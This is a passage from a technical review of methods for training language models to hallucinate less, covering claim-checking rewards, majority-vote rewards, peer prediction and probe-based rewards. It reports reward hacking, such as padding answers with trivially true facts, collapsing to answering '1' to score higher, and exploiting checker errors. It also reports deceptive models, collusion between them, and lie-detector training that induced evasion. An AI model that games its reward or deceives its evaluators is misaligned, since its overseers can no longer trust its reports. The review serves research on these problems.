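Training on precision alone made the model more accurate, but its answers lost most comparisons with the starting model's. Adding the detail term raised precision further because the policy added general statements that were true but irrelevant, which increased both precision and detail. Adding the relevance term instead lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. A bonus of 0.1 can't outweigh the gap in the Wildes example, but GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and the bonus can determine which of several answers with similar precision the update favours.

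A DPO model trained on the same kind of prompts reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the final GRPO model, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. Its preference pairs took no account of relevance, so a closer comparison is GRPO with precision alone, which reached 69.7% precision and won 43.5% of comparisons. The advantage of sampling fresh answers during training therefore seems modest, and much of the difference in helpfulness between DPO and the final GRPO model probably comes from the relevance term.

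The other easy way to gain precision is to write shorter answers. A more accurate answer is often shorter because it leaves out false claims, so a model trained with DPO can learn to be brief instead of accurate. The Meta researchers therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses the cause, which is that claim checks score only what the model writes. Its reward adds a checklist of the information that a good answer to each question should cover. Someone, or some model, must decide beforehand what belongs in the checklist, which brings back part of the work that checking against documents was meant to avoid.

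### One contradiction gives zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, called a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any. The biography of Yo-Yo Ma would earn 0, even if its only mistake were the birth year.

The checker, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the whole answer alongside the eight most relevant passages and looks for contradictions in one pass. Because it skips claim extraction, it can process two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward on the same hardware. To avoid searching the web during training, the researchers collected the documents beforehand. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and searched Google for pages related to the recorded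 answers. They stored up to ten pages per prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, the checker compares the policy's answers with only these stored pages, which become outdated and may not cover topics that the recorded answer left out.

They trained two Qwen3 models and compared the reward with several alternatives. The table below shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first two columns give the share of claims in long answers that the evidence did not support. WildHallucinations is another set of prompts that call for long answers. The short-question column averages the rates of wrong answers on PopQA, which has factual questions, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval gives the model general requests and measures how often a judge model prefers its answers. The last column averages ten skill tests, including AlpacaEval.

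| Training | Biography: unsupported | WildHallucinations: unsupported | Short questions: wrong | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
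| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR lowered the average share of unsupported claims across the two long-answer sets from 61.9% to 37.5%. VeriScore did nearly as well at 40.6%, but it sharply reduced the quality of general answers. Rewarding general quality made hallucination worse. On biographies, Binary RAR cut claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the model dropped mostly false claims.

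The skill tests, which covered instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, showed almost no damage. This result is less impressive because the same tests helped to select the model. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of them. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so this rule either didn't apply to that run or failed to stop it in time.

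On short questions, "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Under the threshold rule for abstention, the policy would need a more than 100% chance of being right to gain from answering, so the reward never encourages it to answer. Only the KL penalty discourages abstention, by keeping the policy close to a starting model that nearly always answered. This worked fairly well in practice. On PopQA, the trained model declined 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

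In a test of different penalty strengths, a coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved answer quality. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit encourages reward hacking. If a reward rises a little for each change in style or each safe extra fact, training will favour those changes. They found that models trained on VeriScore drifted towards irrelevant facts and vague statements that were trivially true. Under Binary RAR, a safe extra fact earns nothing, because the answer can't score above 1. If each claim has some probability of not being contradicted, adding a claim multiplies the answer's chance of a reward by that probability, which can only lower it. The reward therefore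 never encourages padding, but it always encourages shorter answers. VeriScore fails by encouraging padding and Binary RAR by encouraging too little detail, which matches what both research groups observed.

The argument for partial credit is that a binary reward discards most of the information the checker could gather. Min and colleagues compare two texts with precision of 66.7% and 10%. An all-or-nothing rule would give both zero. Binary rewards are also a problem for GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group in which every answer has the same reward. If each claim in a 30-claim answer independently had a 95% chance of passing, only 21% of answers would earn the reward. At 80% per claim, about one answer in 800 would, and almost every group would provide no signal.

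Binary RAR avoids this problem largely because it penalises only contradictions. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from GPT-4's answers against Google results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. At a 2.8% contradiction rate, about 43% of 30-claim answers would contain no contradicted claim. If every claim had to be supported, practically no answers of that length would pass. Smaller models make more mistakes than GPT-4, so the real rates will differ, but it would hardly be possible to train a model on long answers with an all-or-nothing reward for full support.

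The experiments don't isolate the effect of all-or-nothing scoring either. Binary RAR differs from VeriScore in that it gives no partial credit, counts contradictions rather than missing support, and scores the whole text at once. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried changing these separately. Quality still suffered when they gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, when they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, and when they had the checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. They attribute Binary RAR's success to the combination of a binary score and a judgement of the whole answer. Their comparison apparently leaves out the relevance bonus from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which repaired much the same damage in the Meta experiments. Comparing Binary RAR with that fuller reward would be more informative.

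Luo and colleagues provide an outside comparison of the two basic rewards, using the same VeriScore averages as in their tests of confidence labels:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards perform almost equally on this measure, and neither helped the two smaller Qwen models. The measure penalises the shorter answers that Binary RAR produces, and it doesn't capture the loss of general quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with VeriScore. On present evidence, Binary RAR seems safer for a finished model whose other skills matter, provided someone monitors its answer length. Partial credit with a relevance check suits tasks where users want long, detailed texts.

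### Credit for individual claims

Both designs give the whole answer a single reward. If a biography earns an above-average reward, the update makes all of its words more likely, including the false birth year. If a checker has already marked every claim, its marks could be used to reward the words in supported claims and penalize the words in unsupported ones.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, did this by attaching each claim's reward to the place in the text where the claim ends. The policy itself judges its claims against Wikipedia, on a scale from "correct" to "wrong" with hedged and vague statements in between. It also rates how informative each claim is from 1 to 5, so that the policy can't gain by saying very little. They compared rewards at three levels of detail and measured average factual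 precision over three test sets:

| Where the reward goes | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| The whole answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| Each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| Each claim | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Finer-grained credit assignment helped both models, but part of the gain came from answering less often. Qwen answered 59% of the biography prompts, down from 73%. Wen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a policy used as its own judge may approve its own mistakes.

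Claim-level credit makes the checker's errors more harmful, because a wrong mark applies directly to particular words. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each mark by how much it depends on the evidence. The checker scores a claim from 0 to 1, and this score is converted to a number r between −1 (false) and 1 (true). The checker then scores the claim again with the passage's most relevant sentence deleted. The claim's weight w is close to 1 if the score changes a lot, which indicates that the verdict rested on that sentence, and close to 0 if the score hardly changes, because the checker was then probably relying on the claim's wording. In a pilot study with three checkers, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more accurate.

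FARCA combines this with the advantage A that GRPO computed for the whole answer. The words of the claim receive

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose an answer with an advantage of +1 contains a claim with r = −0.8. If w is 0.7, the words of that claim get 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26, so the update makes them less likely while reinforcing the rest of the answer. If w is 0.2, they get +0.64, so the negative r only weakens their reinforcement. During training, r reversed the direction of the update for about 11% of the verified passages.

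Xie and colleagues tested FARCA on models with 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests when trained with FARCA, and 23.2 when trained with GRPO that rewarded only format and a correct final answer. Either spreading each claim's credit over its whole sentence or trusting every verdict fully lowered the average to 24.4. These differences are small, and something else about the runs may have differed. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 53% to 63%, although the factual signal did not apply to the mathematics training data. FARCA checks claims in the reasoning before a short answer, with the relevant Wikipedia passages supplied, so its value for long answers and open web search is still unknown.

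### Errors in search and sources

A checker's accuracy is limited by the documents it finds. In the sample of 320 claims that Song and colleagues checked, 42% were inconclusive, usually because no search result addressed some part of the claim. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search snippet mentioned both the tigers and the era, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported. Other claims can't be split into parts that a search can confirm. Search results may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he was among the best martial artists, without showing that the win "solidified" his reputation.

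A reward based on support counts each of these claims as an error, even if it is true. These mistakes are systematic, affecting obscure subjects and explanations more than plain facts about famous people. A policy trained this way should learn to prefer statements that a web snippet can confirm, which may account for some of the bland writing that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw. A reward based on contradictions makes the opposite mistake, since it fails to penalize an invented detail about a person whom no page describes.

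Sources contain mistakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search engine Perplexity that human checkers had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. In one case, Wikipedia was inconsistent. A table listed one debut-director award for the film *Kick*, but the text listed several for its director. The human checkers were wrong about three other claims. Seven claims counted as errors mainly because the relevant page didn't mention something it presumably would have if it were true. That inference is reasonable for a film role but weak for a donation to charity.

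The choice of search engine seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for well-documented topics. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE, the counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with the original counts. The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for counts of unsupported claims, the label used to identify hallucinations.

A live search engine can also fail to respond, or return different results for the same claim on different days. For this reason, *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to plan its own searches while checking a long answer, uses a fixed local collection of documents during training and Google only for testing. It also adds a training stage aimed at false support, where the checker accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't back up. A policy can exploit that error, like any other systematic false positive.

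### Claim checks in a 2026 model report

Developers have begun to build such checks into the training of complete models. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes reinforcement learning on long research reports. A language model extracts the atomic claims from each report once, and several rewards use that list. The factuality reward compares the claims with an evidence source and checks them against one another, using a map of which claims support which. This second check can catch a conclusion that depends on a false premise, even when no document addresses the conclusion.

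Separate rewards discourage padding. One checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. Another labels each sentence as material, supporting or non-essential and averages the labels' weights. A sentence is material if deleting it would change the advice. A list of facts about immigration law would score badly on both rewards if the question were "Who is Leon Wildes?"

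## Agreement between answers as a substitute for references

Checking claims against documents works only where suitable documents exist. A signal that is easier to obtain uses only the model's own answers. When a model has learned a fact, repeated samples tend to give the same answer, while invented answers vary. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The share of samples that agree can therefore stand in for a reference answer, but it measures the model's confidence, so it is only as good as the model's calibration.

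### Confidence as a truth score

Tian and colleagues used this idea in the second variant of their DPO experiment. After the usual claim extraction, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" has to become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because the vaguer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might also draw answers about basketball, which would lower agreement even if the model reliably names the right instrument. Llama 1 7B then answers each question 20 times, and a program groups equivalent answers. The claim's score is the largest group's share, so 17 answers of "cello" give 0.85. The average score over a text's claims replaces FActScore in choosing the DPO pairs.

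The score counts the largest group of answers, even when the claim doesn't match them. A biography that calls Ma a flutist leads to the same question about instruments, so the false claim would also score 0.85. The score therefore favours texts about subjects on which the model is confident, and favours correct claims only indirectly. Counting only the answers that match the claim seems a natural fix.

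The method worked fairly well anyway. The table gives the share of claims that were correct, with the reference-based variant for comparison.

| Model and task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, confidence pairs | DPO, FActScore pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 1, medical | 63.0% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama 2, medical | 63.5% | 70.4% | 78.3% |

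On biographies, training on confidence pairs produced most of the gain in accuracy, but it did so by removing claims. Llama 2's errors per biography fell to 2.1, about as low as with FActScore pairs. Its correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3, whereas FActScore pairs had raised them. On medical questions, Llama 1 made slightly more errors after training on confidence pairs (6.9 per answer, up from 6.3). The results were also measured with FActScore, which somewhat favours the pairs built from it.

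### Rewarding the most common answer

Short answers need no claim extraction. The policy samples G answers a₁ to a_G to one question, and the most frequent answer, â, serves as the reference:

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", a common misconception. The vote makes "Sydney" the reference answer, so all ten false answers receive the full reward. GRPO makes no update when all ten rewards are equal, so the error remains. The confidence score gives the claim 1.0, which is higher than the score of a true claim that appears in only six of ten samples.

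When a few samples disagree with a false majority, training makes the error worse. If eight samples are "Sydney" and two are "Canberra", each "Sydney" has an advantage of +0.5 and each "Canberra" −2. The update makes the true answer, "Canberra", rarer, so it will probably get fewer votes next time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

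*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, sampling more answers makes the majority vote settle on the wrong one whenever each sample is right less than half the time. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote over 11 samples picks the right answer about 25% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples only about 2%.

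Yet majority-vote training often works in mathematics. One reason, according to *CoRE* (2026), is that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, many other wrong answers don't match it and so still receive no reward.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer another explanation for why majority voting can work even when some of its labels are wrong. Each update combines the signals from hundreds of questions, and a question's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when they push the model in a common direction. To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between updates from faulty rewards and updates from correct ones, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1, but reversing the same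 share by a rule based on answer length cut it to 0.29. Updates from majority voting had a cosine of 0.997.

Despite this agreement at each step, full training runs with true labels did better. On 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, because the wrong answers then agree with each other.

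Longer training runs can collapse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on majority votes ended up answering "1" to nearly every mathematics problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer really is 1. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own confidence or agreement. They argue that all such rewards reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

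### Majority votes on factual questions

For factual questions, the best evidence is indirect and not encouraging. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions without written reasoning, using a reward for correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, although no test question asked about a fact from the training set. A majority vote over 32 answers from the model before this training was barely more accurate than its ordinary answers. Such votes would probably be wrong for more than half of the questions if used as training labels.

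Their next experiment suggests that the vote is right mostly where there is little to learn. They sorted the training questions by how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples, and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group:

| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Share of the full training gain |
|---|---|
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 0 | 83% |

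A majority vote would label the first group correctly and almost all of the last group incorrectly. The last group was still valuable because the model occasionally produced the right answer during training and the grader marked it correct. A majority-vote reward would give that rare answer 0. Yang and colleagues did not train on vote labels, but the improvement on unseen facts shows that learning carries over between questions, so some of the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues found might occur here too. However, it would have to offset far more wrong labels than in Wilson and colleagues' mathematics runs.

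Other methods keep reference answers and supplement them with agreement. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) compares each reasoning step with the reasoning in the other samples to catch factual errors. It weights each comparison by the reward the other sample received for its final answer.

### Checking the model's knowledge once

An outside check can break the feedback loop without running at every training step. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLCF, a method from the Chinese company Baidu that does all its fact-checking before training. The untrained model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims and retrieves ten Wikipedia documents for each, and a verifier model marks the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question.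 The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small model that rates a claim's truthfulness from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

During reinforcement learning, a model compares the policy's answer with the checklist. If the answer agrees with C items, contradicts X and omits M, the main rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{C}{C+X+M},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{C}{C+X},\qquad R_{\text{truth}}=\text{average score of all claims}$$

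The best setting gave recall and precision a weight of ¼ each and the scorer's average rating of the claims a weight of ½. With a checklist of 20 facts, an answer that states ten correctly, gets two wrong and omits eight has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.83. If the scorer rates its claims at 0.7 on average, the total is about 0.68, before smaller terms for format, length and general quality.

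Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B with different parts of the reward. The last two columns of the table are for LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics. Recall counts supported claims, up to a maximum of 32.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki: precision | LongWiki: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Truthfulness scorer only | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 |
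| Both (KLCF) | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.473 | 0.532 |

The scorer alone made the model accurate but terse, and the checklist alone did little for accuracy. Using both improved accuracy without losing detail. KLCF's advantage over a FActScore reward is less clear on accuracy alone. When training started from an already fine-tuned model, the FActScore reward reached 57.6% accuracy and KLCF 55.7%, though KLCF's answers had much higher recall. After a one-off preparation of 20 hours, KLCF took about 2 seconds to score an answer, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore.

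KLCF doesn't use live search, but both the checklist and the scorer depend on Wikipedia and on the verifier that checks claims against it. The model's samples only determine which facts can enter the checklist. If all eight samples say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the verifier should refute the claim, which then becomes a negative example for the scorer. A fact that the model never states in eight attempts can't enter the checklist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tying rewards to the untrained model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on the scorer's training on Wikipedia to limit this.

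### Peer prediction

Agreement can also involve other models. In the short post *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed training a model to give answers that a copy of itself judges truthful, but predicted little improvement because the model would probably learn a style that looks truthful to itself.

Economists developed peer prediction to collect honest answers from crowds without anyone having to judge whether the answers are true. The method pays each person for how much their answer improves predictions of the others' answers. Suppose several people have read the same book and each answers a question about it. Their honest answers all depend on what the book says, so one reader's answer helps to predict another's, whereas a made-up answer doesn't.

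Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, the scorer, estimates the probability of model t's answer A_t twice, first without and then with model s's answer A_s in view. Model s earns the difference in log-probability, summed over the other models and over all scorers j:

$$S_s=\sum_{t\neq s}\sum_j\left[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\right]$$

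If seeing A_s raises the probability of A_t from 0.2 to 0.5, model s receives a reward of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is ln 0.5, or about -0.69.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem states that honest reporting is an equilibrium. If all the other models answer honestly and the scorers give honest probabilities, no model can raise its expected score by reporting something else. This is because an honest model's expected score equals the information its answer carries about the others' answers, and distorting an answer can't add information. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The theorem assumes that all models and scorers share the same beliefs about how the answers are jointly distributed, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. Their second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty remains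 approximately optimal if there are enough models and scorers, drawn from one population, and the differences between their beliefs are bounded.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If every model swapped "true" and "false" in its reports, the reports would predict each other just as well, and a scorer that accounted for the swap would give each model the same score as before. A report also counts as honest if it matches the model's belief, even when that belief is false.

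In the training experiment, presented at ICLR 2026, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To try to undo the damage, they had four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answer questions from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. A scorer with 135 million parameters ranked the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a model judge, which rated each answer directly, recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The setup was favourable, however, because three of the four copies answering each question were honest.

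Small scorers also did better at peer prediction in other tests. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for peer prediction and −0.02 for direct judging. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for direct judging. Correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak scorer can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. A developer with a good judge should probably use direct judging. Peer prediction seems most useful when the models being trained are much stronger than any trusted judge.

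### Collusion

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction just rewards resemblance to the majority. They used models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small scorers still separated honest models from deceptive ones. They add that majority voting can't handle long explanations, and that it produces a tie whenever there are only two participants and they disagree.

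With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers still scored higher at half, but the results became inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. A single model that switched from honesty to deception still scored lower on average, which fits the theorem. Qiu and colleagues concede that their theorems cover only such individual deviations and that collusion remains an open problem. Collusion may matter more in training than in evaluation because, if all the participants are copies of one policy, an update changes them all together and no copy deviates alone.

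### Shared errors

Models can also make the same mistake without colluding, because they were trained on similar texts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Using better models doesn't solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

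Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so individually at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, but 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. A common way to reduce the correlation is to choose models from different families. In tests with probes on 15 models, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. When the models gave written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

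Peer prediction has the same problem. Suppose a scorer expects "Sydney" from another model with 80% probability. Seeing the answer "Sydney" might raise that to 90%, for a score of 0.12, while seeing "Canberra" might lower it to 50%, for a score of −0.47. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can in principle help the scorer predict other models' mistakes, as a good student can often guess where classmates will go wrong. That seems more plausible for a worked solution than for a bare fact, and their results by subject are consistent with this. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

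*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward that penalises wrong answers for agreeing with one another, but it needs a reference answer to identify which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check without labels, using pairs of opposite claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as if they had agreed on the truth.

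## Rewards read from a model's internal activations

Measuring agreement between answers requires sampling many answers and uses only their text. A program with access to the model's internals can instead look for signs of uncertainty while the model writes a single answer. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. A probe uses these activations to estimate, for example, how likely a claim is to be false.

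### Information that doesn't reach the text

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The probes worked best on the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe at that position had an AUROC of 0.85 for a Mistral model, against 0.75 for the best score based on the model's word probabilities. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, and a majority vote therefore couldn't help much, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points.

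*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more of a model's knowledge a probe can recover than the model's outputs show. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and counted how often a scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe beat the best output-based method by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning could therefore make little use of the probe's information about those questions.

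It isn't clear why models leave this information unused. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, suggests three possible reasons. Models also write fiction, so a model may not treat a request as asking for accurate recall. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident invention. The parts of the network that check a fact may be poorly connected to the parts that write the answer.

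### Training and testing a probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

Here **h** is the list of activations at one token, **w** holds the weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

Training a probe requires labelled examples. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers. Several models answered the prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the names, dates and citations in the answers as supported or not. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations alone. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a measure of disagreement between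 samples. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe may need few labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of 0.805 for a probe trained on 100 questions and 0.834 for one trained on 1,000.

### From labels to rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims and to repair those it does make. Their method has five steps:

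1. Gemma writes four answers to each LongFact++ prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts about 5 million checkable claims and checks each one twice with web search. It marks 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The rest are undecided, including any claim on which the two checks disagree.
2. Gemma responds to each unsupported claim by keeping, retracting or correcting it, and Gemini grades the corrections and retractions. At this stage only 15% of the corrections fix the error, while 69% of the retractions withdraw the right detail.
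3. Four probes learn to predict Gemini's judgements from Gemma's activations. One locates claims, one estimates whether a claim is unsupported, one grades corrections and one grades retractions.
4. Reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes new answers, and the first two probes flag claims that they rate at least 70% likely to be unsupported. The policy then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim.
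5. The other two probes score the responses, and a method similar to GRPO updates the policy.

A correction's reward is the probe's estimate of the chance that it fixed the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier to learn, so their score is multiplied by 0.65. Before that, an adjustable deduction is subtracted to steer retractions towards 40% of responses. If the probe gives a retraction 0.9 and the deduction is 0.1, the reward is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52. A frozen copy of Gemma also judges the wording, and unreadable responses earn −0.2 while vague ones earn 0.

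These rules give no reward for keeping a claim, which is a problem when a probe wrongly flags a true one. The untrained model kept more than a third of such claims, but the trained model kept almost none.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, an update could raise the reward by changing those activations without making the text more accurate. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing its text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful practice tasks, freezes the model being read for the same reason.

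This precaution doesn't guarantee that higher-scoring text is more accurate. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on conditions.

In Prasad and colleagues' run, the rewarded behaviour improved, as graded by Gemini. The share of correctly flagged errors that the policy fixed rose from 4% to about 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to about 36%. The reward probes worked as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's, so a developer wouldn't need to keep the frozen copy running after training.

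### What makes up the 58% reduction

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. For each flagged claim, the policy wrote 32 responses. The program took a majority vote on whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, then inserted the response of that type with the highest probe score. The table shows how the reduction builds up, averaged over three runs.

| Setup | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the reduction |
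|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting errors that these resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part comes from inserting the corrections and retractions while the policy is still writing the answer. The policy then continues from the corrected text, so it is less likely to build on an early mistake, and it also seems to become more careful overall. The last row is a net figure, since these changes resolve about 3.1 errors per answer but wrongly retract or alter about 0.9 true claims.

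The headline figure therefore describes a model running with its probes. The trained policy alone gives the 10% reduction. The untrained model with the same probes and inserted responses already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so more than half of the total required no reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions reached 39%, though in a single run. Choosing the best of 32 responses added little, since a single response gave about 57%.

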